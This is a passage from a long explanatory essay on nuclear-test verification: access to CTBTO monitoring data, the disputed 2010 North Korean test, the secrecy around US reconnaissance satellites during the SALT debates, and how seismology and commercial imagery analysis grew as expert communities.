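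The International Monitoring System's data are less accessible. They belong to the member states, according to *International Data Centre*, a page by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Every signatory has a right to all the data and makes its own final judgement about a suspicious event. The organisation's 2025 annual report (CTBTO, 2026) counts 187 signatories and describes a programme to give each of them the capacity to use the data. A government needs someone who can analyse gamma-ray spectra to make much use of the radionuclide data.

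Researchers without a government account go through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre. The conditions on CTBTO's *vDec* page are fairly strict, although access is free:

- As a rule an organisation, not an individual, must apply, and the CTBTO must approve the project as viable science.
- The organisation and the researchers sign a confidentiality contract, which names at most three people who may request data and gives their nationalities.
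- Researchers get only the data that the project needs, for a limited period and area.
- They may publish results, but they may not publish the raw data or pass them on.

CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* requires an advance copy of each publication, which can go ahead if the secretariat does not object within five working days. This is much lighter than the prepublication review that former US intelligence officials face, since the secretariat checks only that the paper sticks to scientific results. A more serious restriction is that the policy excludes the data centre's products for "specific verification cases", where an outside check would matter most.

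Some states have gone further on their own. Data from underwater-sound stations on Australian, British and American territory have been freely available since 2014, according to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

The scientific argument for releasing the data is that wider use improves both the data and the methods for analysing them. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science*, a conference poster, argues for wider access under the present contracts because research on other subjects improves the algorithms that separate explosions from noise, and heavy use improves data quality as more users find more faults. Another argument is public safety. The network recorded the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami when there was no arrangement for sharing its data, and NTI's *Nuclear Testing* says the disaster helped persuade states to allow some civil uses.

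Governments have reasons to withhold data as well. A xenon record can show when a neighbour's reactor starts up or shuts down, or how much a medical-isotope company emits. Full release would also let anyone accuse a state of testing on the basis of a few odd readings, before governments had looked into them. Both sides can cite Article IV of the treaty, which requires the protection of confidential information about civil and military activities but also says that the treaty does not restrict the exchange of data for science. The worry about commercial and military information seems to me weakest for old data, because a reactor's shutdown ten years ago is rarely sensitive.

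### The 2010 North Korea dispute

In May 2010 four stations around North Korea recorded unusual fission products. On 13 May a South Korean government station at Geojin, near the border, measured 2.45 millibecquerels per cubic metre of xenon-133 and 10.01 of xenon-135. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 was about 4, while the previous maximum since 2007 was 0.55. From 15 May the treaty network's filter station on Okinawa detected barium-140 and its decay product lanthanum-140 for about a week. The station at Ussuriysk in Russia detected lanthanum-140, and the one at Takasaki detected xenon.

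The general conclusion among specialists who saw the data was "Hell, we cannot explain them," De Geer recalled in Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*. De Geer's 2012 article proposed a secret nuclear test in North Korea on about 11 May as the explanation. The barium was the main evidence. Its parent, xenon-140, must have reached the open air within seconds or minutes of fission, but the stations found no iodine or tellurium, which a reactor accident would also have released. An underground explosion could have forced the gas out while the rock held back everything else. The ratio of lanthanum to barium on the first Okinawa filter dated the fission to 06:00 UTC on 11 May, with a range covering 10 and 11 May. Weather models traced the air back over North Korea.

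Other parts of the argument were weaker. No seismic station had reported an explosion, so De Geer put the yield below 50 tonnes of TNT, or up to about 200 tonnes if a cavity had muffled the explosion. The Geojin figures came from a South Korean legislator, Kim Seon-dong, who had mentioned only two isotopes. De Geer took this to mean that the station had found no xenon-133m, and could explain its absence only if older xenon was already in the cavity. Largely on this basis, he proposed an earlier test in the same place in April. That timing also matched a North Korean newspaper's claim of successful nuclear fusion on 15 April.

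De Geer had obtained the treaty network's readings through a website for government-nominated users, but the article printed them in a table that anyone could use. Wright combined the printed figures with a public weather model and found that the air reaching both Okinawa and Geojin could have come from near the known North Korean test site. He also looked for sources other than a nuclear test. The ratio in a leak from a reactor just after start-up would take about 40 hours to fall from 70 to the Geojin value, so only reactors within roughly 1,200 kilometres were plausible. Wright checked sites in Japan, South Korea, China, Taiwan and Russia and found two that could barely fit, a South Korean power station and a Russian naval base.

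Wright also rejected some of De Geer's evidence. Published background figures showed that xenon levels at Takasaki were normal, and one sample from the station contained xenon-135 without xenon-133, which an explosion days earlier could not have produced. De Geer's 2013 follow-up, *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea*, acknowledged that the explosion dates originally estimated from the dust and the gas had agreed only at the edges of their uncertainty ranges. A single explosion in May turned out to be enough to explain the readings.

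Seismologists could test De Geer's claim without access to the treaty network. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched the records of an open station in north-eastern China, using signals from North Korea's known tests as templates. They found no sign of a well-coupled explosion larger than about one tonne on any of the five days De Geer had proposed.

Zhang and Wen (2015), in *Seismological evidence for a low-yield nuclear test on 12 May 2010*, then reported a tiny seismic event at about 00:09 UTC on 12 May, some nine minutes after the period that Schaff's group had searched. Using records from Chinese stations that were closed to other researchers, they placed it within a kilometre of the 2009 test and estimated its yield at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.8. The event gave De Geer's claim a seismic signal but did not fit it well. De Geer had estimated that the first leak alone contained the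 fission products of about one tonne of yield, within a factor of ten, which is a large share to escape from a 2.9-tonne explosion. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) noted that North Korea's fusion announcement came more than seven hours before the event, and found satellite images of the test site inconclusive. In 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis called De Geer's original two-test scenario extraordinarily artificial.

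Other seismologists found the event in open data from a temporary network. Paul Richards, one of the three who had found nothing in 2012, at first reported "some confirming evidence" in a conference abstract, *Discussion of a claimed explosion on 12 May 2010 in North Korea* (2015). In a fuller study, *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Kim, Richards and colleagues compared the strength of P-waves with that of the slower, shearing S-waves, which are relatively stronger in earthquakes. They derived a method from 12 known earthquakes and 12 known explosions recorded at the open Chinese station, then applied it to records from the Dongbei network, a group of stations near the border that a Canadian-based seismologist had run. The method classified North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests as explosions and the 2010 event as an earthquake.

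Kim's group could not get Zhang and Wen's recordings, so they read the values off a graph in the published paper. Those values also placed the event among the earthquakes. The US Defense and Energy departments helped fund the group's work, which undercut an accusation against North Korea.

The group acknowledged that it had no rigorous proof of an earthquake. It had also tried its method on a second network, with mixed results. A test derived from that network's data misclassified about half of the earthquakes at the original station. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) addressed this weakness. It used the same Dongbei network, argued that researchers must calibrate each station separately, and classified the event as a small explosion within two kilometres of the 2009 test.

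The dispute is still open. The barium is hard to explain without a sudden burst of fission, and no one has identified a convincing source outside North Korea. The link to the seismic event of 12 May is much less certain, since two groups have drawn opposite conclusions using data from the same stations. Both sides have published their reasoning, whereas governments kept most studies of the 1979 flash off South Africa secret. Geojin's full xenon record would show whether xenon-133m was really absent. An inspection of the site could have looked for evidence of an explosion, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and North Korea has not signed it.

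## What did the secrecy of reconnaissance satellites do to debate on arms treaties?

For most of the 1970s, American officials had to defend the SALT agreements without saying that the United States photographed Soviet missiles from orbit, which made them look evasive. Secrecy also kept knowledge of the satellites' limits within a small group inside the government, and some negotiators came to expect too much of the satellites. It probably had less effect on the treaties' opponents, because most of their complaints concerned Soviet conduct that American intelligence had already detected.

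### What the satellites could count

The 1972 SALT Interim Agreement on offensive missiles froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at about 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. It also capped modern Soviet missile submarines at 62. Satellites were well suited to checking these limits because a silo takes months to build and stays where it is, and a submarine has to spend time in a construction yard and in port. The SALT II treaty of 1979 added limits on heavy bombers, which are visible on airfields.

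The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes the satellite cameras used to count weapons. CORONA satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, photographed huge areas in enough detail to show buildings, submarines and aircraft. From 1963 GAMBIT took sharper pictures of fewer targets, which analysts used to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load. HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971, combined wide coverage with fine detail. By 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had started no new missile complex in the past year, because they reasoned that CORONA would have photographed one.

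Photographs were much less useful for judging what a missile could do. Captain John Meceda, who followed the negotiations for the National Reconnaissance Office, noted in 1969 that planners wanted to limit throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, without explaining how anyone would check it. For such questions the United States relied on telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Ships, aircraft, ground stations around the Soviet Union and, later, satellites intercepted it.

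The satellites also complicated one proposed ban. In October 1969 officials considered forbidding any rocket to release several objects in space, which would have stopped tests of missiles with several separately aimed warheads. But American satellites released several objects too, since CORONA and GAMBIT each sent film home in two capsules and HEXAGON would have four. Colonel Lew Allen of the reconnaissance office looked for a definition that would ban the warheads and allow the capsules. Capsules slowed down high in the atmosphere, while warheads usually kept their speed. But a country could test a warhead with almost any weight or drag, and Allen found no definition that anyone could verify.

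Another dispute was over whether the Soviets could upgrade the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, to shoot down ballistic missiles. Some American defence technologists thought they could, and the CIA disagreed. During the talks in June 1970, a Soviet official said that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually every component. A CIA officer involved thought this largely settled the question. Allen, by then a general, was still worried in 1972. Photographs would probably not reveal an anti-missile weapon disguised as an anti-aircraft one, and its designers could test it without telemetry, since ordinary anti-aircraft tests often used none.

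### How the reconnaissance office took on the treaty

In spring 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled the HEXAGON satellite programme to save money. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, objected, and a CIA official wrote papers showing that every American SALT proposal depended on HEXAGON's wide coverage. Nixon restored HEXAGON and cancelled a crewed reconnaissance station instead. Officials at the National Reconnaissance Office saw that treaty verification was now a strong argument for their satellites.

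They then estimated how many satellite missions the treaty would require. The office planned four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. In the worst case it expected to need six of each, which would cost an extra $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. The additional HEXAGONs would photograph built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile anti-missile launchers. In practice the office launched only three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973, and one a year after 1975. The existing satellites could monitor compliance with the treaty during their other missions.

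In February 1971 an officer at the reconnaissance office wrote that the staff's main concern had been "to moderate the patent optimism regarding verification" in the studies under review. Other agencies had been describing the satellites' abilities, and the office had too small a part in the discussions to correct them, so it asked for a formal role as a consultant. Secrecy therefore affected the debate even among people with clearances, because those who best knew the satellites' limits were not always there to explain them.

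In May 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed an open satellite system used only to check compliance with the treaty. The United States could have used its pictures to challenge a violation first detected by secret means, without revealing its spy satellites. The government rejected the idea. Later, a Soviet anti-missile radar near Moscow illuminated an American signals satellite. The United States could have treated this as interference with its means of verification. The State Department wanted to protest, but the reconnaissance office did not want the Soviets to learn that the satellite had collected data from the radar.

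### A secret that many people knew

The government had not always hidden these programmes. Richelson (2008), in *Out of the Black*, recounts that President Eisenhower wanted an early Air Force reconnaissance satellite project, SAMOS, to remain unclassified, and that the Pentagon's April 1961 telephone directory listed its director. President Kennedy imposed secrecy because he feared that the Soviets, who had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, would feel obliged to attack satellites too if the United States openly admitted using them. According to Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, some advisers warned that the Soviets could more easily portray a hidden programme as illicit.

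The United States secretly created the National Reconnaissance Office in September 1961 to coordinate the satellites of the CIA and the Air Force. By 1963 the office's name was classified Secret and the existence of its programme was classified Top Secret. Even most people with ordinary security clearances were not supposed to learn officially that the country had reconnaissance satellites.

Officials distinguished the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, the bare admission that it took place, from "facts about" it. By the 1970s the "fact of" was still classified, but officials had disclosed it publicly. President Johnson had told an audience in Tennessee in the 1960s that satellites photographed Soviet missiles, and Secretary of State William Rogers mentioned surveillance satellites in 1972. That June, Nixon referred to interference with "a satellite in orbit used for verification" in his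 unclassified message sending the SALT agreements to Congress. Helms then reminded the intelligence agencies that the rules had not changed, in a memo that the staff of the National Reconnaissance Office (1972) forwarded to the office's director.

### The argument in 1972

The SALT agreements forced a decision on whether to acknowledge the satellites, because senators were bound to ask what "national technical means" were. The National Reconnaissance Office's *"Fact of" Activity Since September 1971* (1972) lists each agency's position in January 1972. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to acknowledge the satellites without restrictions. The CIA was willing to admit only that they existed. The reconnaissance office's staff opposed even that, as did the military chiefs informally. The memo's author understood that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national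 security adviser, wanted to get the agreements through without a long debate "at virtually any cost".

In *Letter to Ambassador Johnson on "Fact Of"* (1972), John McLucas, the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, defended the rule against mentioning reconnaissance satellites. He conceded that it looked foolish, but argued that officials who could not mention the satellites at all were unlikely to discuss how well they worked, so the rule indirectly protected the real secrets. He also doubted that a limited admission would satisfy anyone who distrusted the treaty, and thought a detailed one would help the Soviets hide things.

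McLucas's deputy, Naka (1972), in *Joint Paper on Disclosure*, gave Defense Secretary Melvin Laird the arguments for and against admitting to satellite reconnaissance. Admission would make government spokesmen's work easier, might add some credibility, and could help the world to accept reconnaissance from space. It would also be irreversible. Naka mentions another option, from a State Department draft, of stating how confident the government was that it could verify the agreements. The agencies all seem to have thought this unwise or impractical. It deserved more attention, since it addressed what a doubtful senator would want to know.

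Five Pentagon officials also advised Laird to stay silent. In *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, Tucker, McLucas and colleagues argued that no enforceable line separated the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance from the "facts about" it. Some officials feared that the public would know the extent and limits of the satellites within months of an admission, and that "the wound will not heal". The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty protected monitoring only if it accorded with international law, and the group also worried that countries that disliked foreign satellites overhead might lead a movement to declare them illegal. If senators asked, officials could reply that the country had several means of verification and that "it is our policy not to discuss them even in broad qualitative terms".

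Tucker and colleagues accepted that this was awkward, but did not think it would lose votes. The agreements' critics said the United States had conceded too much, and few complained about verification. Tucker and colleagues were right about the politics of that year, and the Senate approved the ABM Treaty in August by 88 votes to 2.

Laird disagreed with these advisers. In a memo of 8 June he told Kissinger that the satellites were widely known and that admitting to them would make the government's assurances credible. Two of Kissinger's aides recommended against admitting to them, and Kissinger took their advice within days.

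### "Holding the fig leaf"

By 1974 William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, wanted the government to admit that it had reconnaissance satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office's *USIB Meeting on Release of "Fact Of"* (1974) is one officer's account of a discussion among the heads of the intelligence agencies that July. Colby said it made no sense in an open society to keep a secret that everyone knew, and called the policy "holding the fig leaf". Admiral dePoix agreed, and thought an admission would let the government publish selected photographs to support what it said about foreign threats. An official from the Atomic Energy Commission expected the press to ridicule such a foolish secret.

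General Allen argued against release. He said the secrecy rule stopped contractors and procurement staff from talking about their work. It also protected the satellites that intercepted signals, which were more vulnerable because a country that knew about them could hide or change its transmissions. Allen said the policy was effective, however silly it looked. The Navy's representative said his service was 51 to 49 in favour of release.

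The State Department and the arms control agency now opposed admitting that the reconnaissance satellites existed. They were worried about the United Nations, where governments were arguing over civilian satellites that photographed the Earth, and where Brazil had proposed a treaty requiring the consent of any country observed from space. The National Reconnaissance Office's staff shared this concern. Its *NRO Staff Opinion on the USIB Declassification Motion* (1974) concedes that the silence "seems ludicrous on its surface", but credits it with keeping other countries from voicing objections. The United States could defend its civilian satellites by pointing out that anyone could have the pictures, a defense it could not make for the secret ones.

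In August, Colby sent Kissinger the question of whether to disclose the satellites. He pointed out that when officials were asked in public about arms control, they had to either break the security rules or seem unresponsive. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wrote the next day that there was little to gain from disclosure and much to lose. Officials raised the matter again in 1976 and 1977, but the government kept the secret both times.

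### Carter's acknowledgement

The politics changed with SALT II because its opponents argued that the Soviets had cheated on the first agreements and would cheat again. In August 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, asked President Carter to acknowledge the satellites. Warren Christopher, Vance's deputy, said the intended audience was people who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating".

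Blake's *Satellite Reconnaissance Security Policy Alternatives* (1978), a CIA file, contains an options paper on whether to admit to satellite reconnaissance, along with the CIA's objections. The options paper notes that much of the public might not understand the phrase "national technical means", and that using it could make the administration seem to be covering up a weak case. The CIA's administrative and security officials replied that admitting to the satellites without releasing pictures would be "an empty shell" and would not convert any "Doubting Thomases". They wanted a two-month study first.

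By then the Soviets knew far more than the fact that the satellites existed. William Kampiles, a former CIA employee now awaiting trial, had sold them the manual for the KH-11, a newer reconnaissance satellite. Secrecy now mainly protected the line between admitting that satellites existed and discussing what they could do.

Carter approved the change on 21 September and announced it in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October. The administration had prepared answers to 31 likely questions and allowed only one press office to give them. It acknowledged only photographic satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) told staff that their organisation was "still not officially admissible" and that all existing security rules still applied.

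The feared reactions did not come. A State Department survey two weeks later reported that congressional offices regarded the announcement as "a bit of a non-event" and that neither the Soviets nor the allies had objected. The survey also found that the admission had not ended public doubts about verification, and suggested that the government might have to discuss satellites further to overcome the cynicism. In the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978), an official pointed out that the agency had predicted the doubts would continue. The CIA had reason to say so because it had been sceptical from the start, but the State Department had pushed for the admission and its own survey reached the same conclusion.

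The wider erosion of secrecy that officials had feared was very slow. The government did not admit until 1987 that its satellites could send back pictures in near real time, and it acknowledged signals satellites only in 1996. The reconnaissance office even became more secret for a time. The Washington Post had published a long article about it in 1973, and for some years the Pentagon's press office would confirm its existence if a reporter asked. In 1979 officials working for Stansfield Turner, Carter's Director of Central Intelligence, concluded that the office's name no longer met the test for classification. A consultant's 1980 paper on whether to declassify the name mentioned the press office's practice, and the Pentagon then stopped confirming that the office existed. When Turner wrote an article for Foreign Affairs in 1991, he had to call it the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency". The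 government acknowledged the office's existence on 18 September 1992.

### Would more disclosure have persuaded the sceptics?

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made the case against trusting the Soviets in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), four months before Carter's speech. The paper reviewed the alleged violations of the first SALT agreements and the State Department's answers, which had appeared in the Congressional Record that February.

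| Allegation | The US government's answer | What the argument was about |
|---|---|---|
| About 150 extra silos, found in 1973 | They were launch control centres, as the Soviets said | Whether they could later hold missiles |
| The SS-19 missile, at about 100 cubic metres, replaced the SS-11, at 69 | The Soviets had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile | The wording of the agreement |
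| Covers over submarine yards | They had not prevented verification, and the practice had stopped growing by early 1975 | Soviet intentions, and an exemption for existing practices |
| Late dismantling of 41 old launchers | The Soviets admitted the delay, then made the launchers unusable | Soviet reliability |
| Lasers aimed at American infrared sensors in 1975 | The sensors had seen fires from broken gas pipelines | What the sensors had recorded |

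Only the laser allegation depended mainly on secret sensor data. Aviation Week had reported that the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as that from a missile launch or a natural fire. Publishing the measurements might have helped settle the dispute, but it would have shown the Soviets how the sensors responded.

Elsewhere, as in the debate over silo size, both sides largely accepted what American intelligence had seen. The agreement allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15 per cent but did not say whether depth and diameter could both grow. If both grew by 15 per cent, the volume would rise by a factor of 1.15³, or about 1.52. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress that the negotiating record allowed the full 15 per cent in only one dimension. Satellite photographs could show a silo's size but not which reading of the agreement was correct.

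The Heritage Foundation study did not depend on proving large-scale cheating, either. It considered it implausible that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles that the United States was sure to notice. It mainly argued that small evasions and exploited loopholes showed how the Soviets approached agreements. The State Department's report had disclosed a good deal about compliance, and the study used those details to raise further objections. More facts about the satellites would have done little to answer the study, though one study cannot represent every sceptic.

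The people Christopher had in mind might have been easier to persuade, because released photographs could have shown them that the United States could find and count silos. Photographs would have been less convincing about how many warheads a missile held or how much it could carry. Another approach was to publish the government's level of confidence for each kind of limit, much as the State Department had suggested in 1972. The Senate intelligence committee came close to this in 1979 when it published confidence ratings for SALT II. Compliance disputes could also become public quite quickly. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records a secret hearing on 25 September with the current and former American commissioners to the Standing Consultative Commission, the body in which the two governments discussed suspected violations. The committee published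 the record on 7 November.

### Iran and Afghanistan

Two events in 1979 damaged SALT II for reasons that had little to do with satellite secrecy. After the Iranian revolution early in the year, the United States lost its listening posts in northern Iran, which had intercepted telemetry from Soviet missile tests. This made it harder to monitor the limits that photographs were worst at checking. Opponents could fairly ask how the United States would replace the posts, and admitting that it had photographic satellites did not answer that question.

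The Senate intelligence committee had low confidence in monitoring some provisions, but it found that the treaty would improve American monitoring, since without it the Soviets would be free to conceal more. The Carter administration went further in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a White House statement of 5 October, declaring the issue of verification "satisfactorily resolved".

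Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, while Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the period, many of Carter's other arms control initiatives also lost importance after these crises. The treaty's failure is therefore weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. Some observers had expected the ratification debate to lead to the release of satellite photographs, first to senators and then to the public. The debate never got that far, so no one learned whether the photographs would have changed any votes.

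## Did secrecy keep the expert communities small?

The US government employed many people on satellite reconnaissance despite the secrecy, but they could not publish or teach what they knew, so the public had almost no independent experts to consult on the photographs SALT relied on. Seismology grew quickly and mostly in public during the same years, largely because the Defense Department paid for it. When companies later sold satellite pictures, outside analysts began studying missile sites, even though the government's own pictures stayed secret. Access to data therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, though money and civilian demand mattered too.

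### Seismologists before and after 1960

The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* says that before VELA Uniform, seismology depended on a "handful of dedicated workers", usually with minimal resources. The Seismological Society of America, the field's main American professional body, had about 800 members in 1930 and lost several hundred in the next three years. In the mid-1950s its journal published about 300 pages a year.

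According to Howell's *History of the Seismological Society of America* (2002), the society's membership more than doubled between 1957 and 1975, the number of papers at its annual meetings tripled, and its journal grew to about 2,000 pages a year. Howell writes that VELA money drew hundreds of scientists into the field. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) reports a tenfold increase in university and industrial research on applied seismology and related subjects within five years.

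These figures probably overstate the growth in people. The society began charging authors by the page in 1957, so research grants could pay for a thicker journal. Doubling the membership over 18 years takes only about 4 per cent growth a year, which is modest beside a thirtyfold rise in funding. Doctorates would be a better measure, but Howell's history counts members, papers and pages. The two sources are also not fully independent, since Howell sat on the committee that wrote the 1969 report. ARPA helped sponsor that report, which argued for more support.

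The committee warned that VELA was cutting its spending on basic research and that the country might lose its new seismologists. ARPA's seismic budget did fall during the 1970s. Yet Howell found that membership and journal pages stayed stable from 1975 to 2000, and the Seismological Society of America's *2019 Annual Membership Report* lists 2,831 individual members. Open publication probably helped the field survive the cuts, because people who had learned to analyse seismic records on Pentagon grants could show their published results to an earthquake survey or an oil company.

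### Counting the cleared staff

The CIA had no photo interpreters before 1952, when it recruited Arthur Lundahl from the Navy's interpretation centre to start a small group, according to the CIA's *The Role of Imagery Exploitation in Fulfilling the Intelligence Objectives*. The CIA's *Founding of the National Photographic Interpretation Center* (1961) recounts that the government set up a national centre for several agencies in January 1961. The centre analysed photographs during the Cuban missile crisis and became part of a new mapping agency in 1996. Trajectory Magazine's *The History of NPIC* says that so little was known about the centre that Jack O'Connor, a former intelligence official, wrote a book about it.

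Headcounts are scarce because a federal statute lets the National Reconnaissance Office withhold the number of people it employs, and the office cited that statute in a reply to a Freedom of Information Act request. Fandom's *National Reconnaissance Office*, a page on a volunteer-edited wiki, gives about 3,000 employees. That is close to the Seismological Society's membership, but the comparison is rough because the 3,000 is a recent figure from a weak source and leaves out photo interpreters at other agencies, while the society's membership includes engineers and students. Satellite reconnaissance may well have employed as many people as academic seismology, but the evidence supports no stronger claim.

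Seismologists and reconnaissance staff differed much more in what they could do outside their jobs. For the reconnaissance office's first three decades, most members of Congress and some of its own employees did not know it existed, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *NRO History in Photos* (2024). The office considered it a crime to say its name outside secure facilities and the small circle of cleared staff. A senator could not easily find a former employee who was free to explain its work, whereas Eisenhower's advisers could consult academic seismologists, such as Frank Press, who also published.

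### Commercial satellite pictures

Around 1999 companies began selling high-resolution satellite pictures, giving outsiders a substitute for the ones the government kept secret. This was close to a natural experiment. If a lack of data had been limiting outside expertise, new experts should have appeared. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* describes an example from 2021, when research institute analysts without high-level security clearances exposed closely guarded Chinese nuclear sites.

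Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, made the first discovery shortly before becoming a student at the center's parent institute. He and Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on China's nuclear arsenal, had earlier worked with David La Boon on a list of the units in China's missile force. Eveleth and Lewis then spent weeks examining commercial pictures, according to *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a Washington Post story reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News.

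Lewis and Eveleth (2021) explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* how they recognised silos near Yumen, in Gansu province. China puts a distinctive shelter over a silo while building it. At Jilantai, a missile training area, analysts had already seen silo parts lying outside such shelters, so they knew what the shelters covered. Near Yumen, Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 silo sites about three kilometres apart. Earlier pictures of some sites showed a circular pit before the shelter went up. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, linked each possible launch control centre to ten silos.

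The search required frequent pictures of a wide area. The site covers about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres), while a typical high-resolution picture covers about 30 square miles. Photographing the whole site once would take at least 23 such pictures, and nobody would order them without already suspecting something. The company Planet photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of about three metres, which was enough to show the shelters. Lewis and Eveleth think they could not have found the site without Planet's pictures.

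They also used the older pictures to date the construction. They first said it began after February 2021, but when they checked again they found activity from March 2020 and published a correction.

Other groups soon found two more sites, which the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* describes.

| Site | Silos | Who announced it | Date in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
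| Yumen, Gansu | 120 | Researchers at the James Martin Center | 30 June |
| Hami, Xinjiang | 110 | Federation of American Scientists | 26 July |
| Hanggin Banner, Inner Mongolia | At least 29 | China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's Air University | 12 August |

The three finds totaled about 260 silos in six weeks. In 2020 the Pentagon had estimated that China had around 100 intercontinental missiles. The last find came from inside the US military, so commercial pictures also let government researchers publish without exposing a secret satellite.

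American intelligence probably knew about at least some of the silos already. The Pentagon's reports from 2018 to 2020 had said China appeared to be considering silos for its DF-41 missile. After the first finds, the admiral in charge of US Strategic Command suggested that people who enjoyed looking at commercial pictures of China "keep looking". The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* took this as a strong hint that there were more to find. The outside analysts gave people outside the US government evidence to examine, though they may have told the government little that was new.

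### What the analysts could not see

A picture of a silo does not show whether it holds a missile. China had built decoy silos before. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile, so that the Soviet Union could not tell which ones to attack. Lewis and Eveleth thought Yumen's layout looked more like that plan than like other Chinese missile sites. At the American ratio, Yumen's 120 silos would hold about five missiles, but China could also put a missile in every one. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China was building more silos than missiles, while Eveleth was neutral.

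The number of warheads was also uncertain. Some reports said the DF-41 could carry as many as ten, but previous tests had reportedly carried only two. American photographic satellites had much the same limits in the 1970s, but the government could fill some of the gaps with intercepted telemetry. Outside analysts studying Yumen had no commercial equivalent.

Later in 2021, China had still neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were missile silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. The same article shows how much analysts depend on the companies that sell the pictures. The Federation temporarily removed some images because Maxar, the supplier, does not allow customers to overlay its pictures on a competitor's. Lewis and Eveleth needed Planet's cooperation to get daily high-resolution pictures of Yumen.

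### Was secrecy the main reason?

Seismology had advantages that satellite reconnaissance lacked. Earthquakes gave governments a permanent reason to study it, and Berkeley, Caltech and Saint Louis University had seismologists long before VELA. Oil companies also needed seismology, and by the late 1960s they employed about 3,000 professionals in exploration and development, according to the 1969 National Research Council report. They spent $50–55 million a year on seismic instruments alone, more than ARPA's entire seismic budget of $31 million in 1970. The oil industry had also worked for years on separating weak signals from noise, a problem that became urgent with test detection.

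These advantages do not explain why seismology grew when it did. Earthquakes and oil companies existed before 1958, yet scientists still doubted that the country had enough trained people to run a monitoring network. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research campaign, fits the timing better. The 1969 committee attributed some of the growth to this campaign and to the general expansion of science after the Second World War, but thought that VELA had driven and paid for much of it.

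Money was therefore probably the main influence on the size of the expert communities, and openness affected what the money produced. According to DARPA's *Vela* page, the agency ran workshops and funded research in the United States and abroad. By 1971 anyone could buy the second volume of VESIAC's *A Bibliography of Seismology for Project VELA* (1971). If ARPA had spent the same money only on cleared contractors, it might have trained as many people, but few of them could have passed the work on to students.

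The shortage of American infrasound experts by 1997 is some evidence that secrecy kept the community small, since the government had left basic results unpublished. But the government also needed infrasound less once most tests moved underground, so secrecy may not have been the cause.

Satellites were also far more expensive. The reconnaissance office estimated that an extra HEXAGON mission would cost about $48 million, enough to fund ARPA's university seismology for eight years. No university could have run its own reconnaissance satellite, but universities did not pay for the standard seismograph network either, and they could still use its records. The government could have released some satellite photographs in the same way, so cost does not explain why it did not.

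The commercial satellite market shows that lifting a restriction does not by itself create a large profession. High-resolution pictures went on sale about 22 years before the Yumen discovery, which also depended on Planet's frequent coverage. Even then, small teams made the first two finds. Outside analysts also need salaries, and far fewer civilian jobs involve studying missile silos than studying earthquakes.

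### Training in 2025 and 2026

The US government now relies on open university research to train people for work that is partly secret. The main funder is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. NNSA (2025) announced in December that it had renewed a $25 million grant for the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium, a group of nine universities and six national laboratories led by the University of California, Berkeley. It is the group's fourth award, worth $5 million a year for five years, and part of its purpose is to train nuclear scientists, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Renews University Consortium Grant For Research & Development*. The members met in Berkeley on 24 March 2026 to begin the new term, as PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration University Consortia*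 records. (PNNL is the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.)

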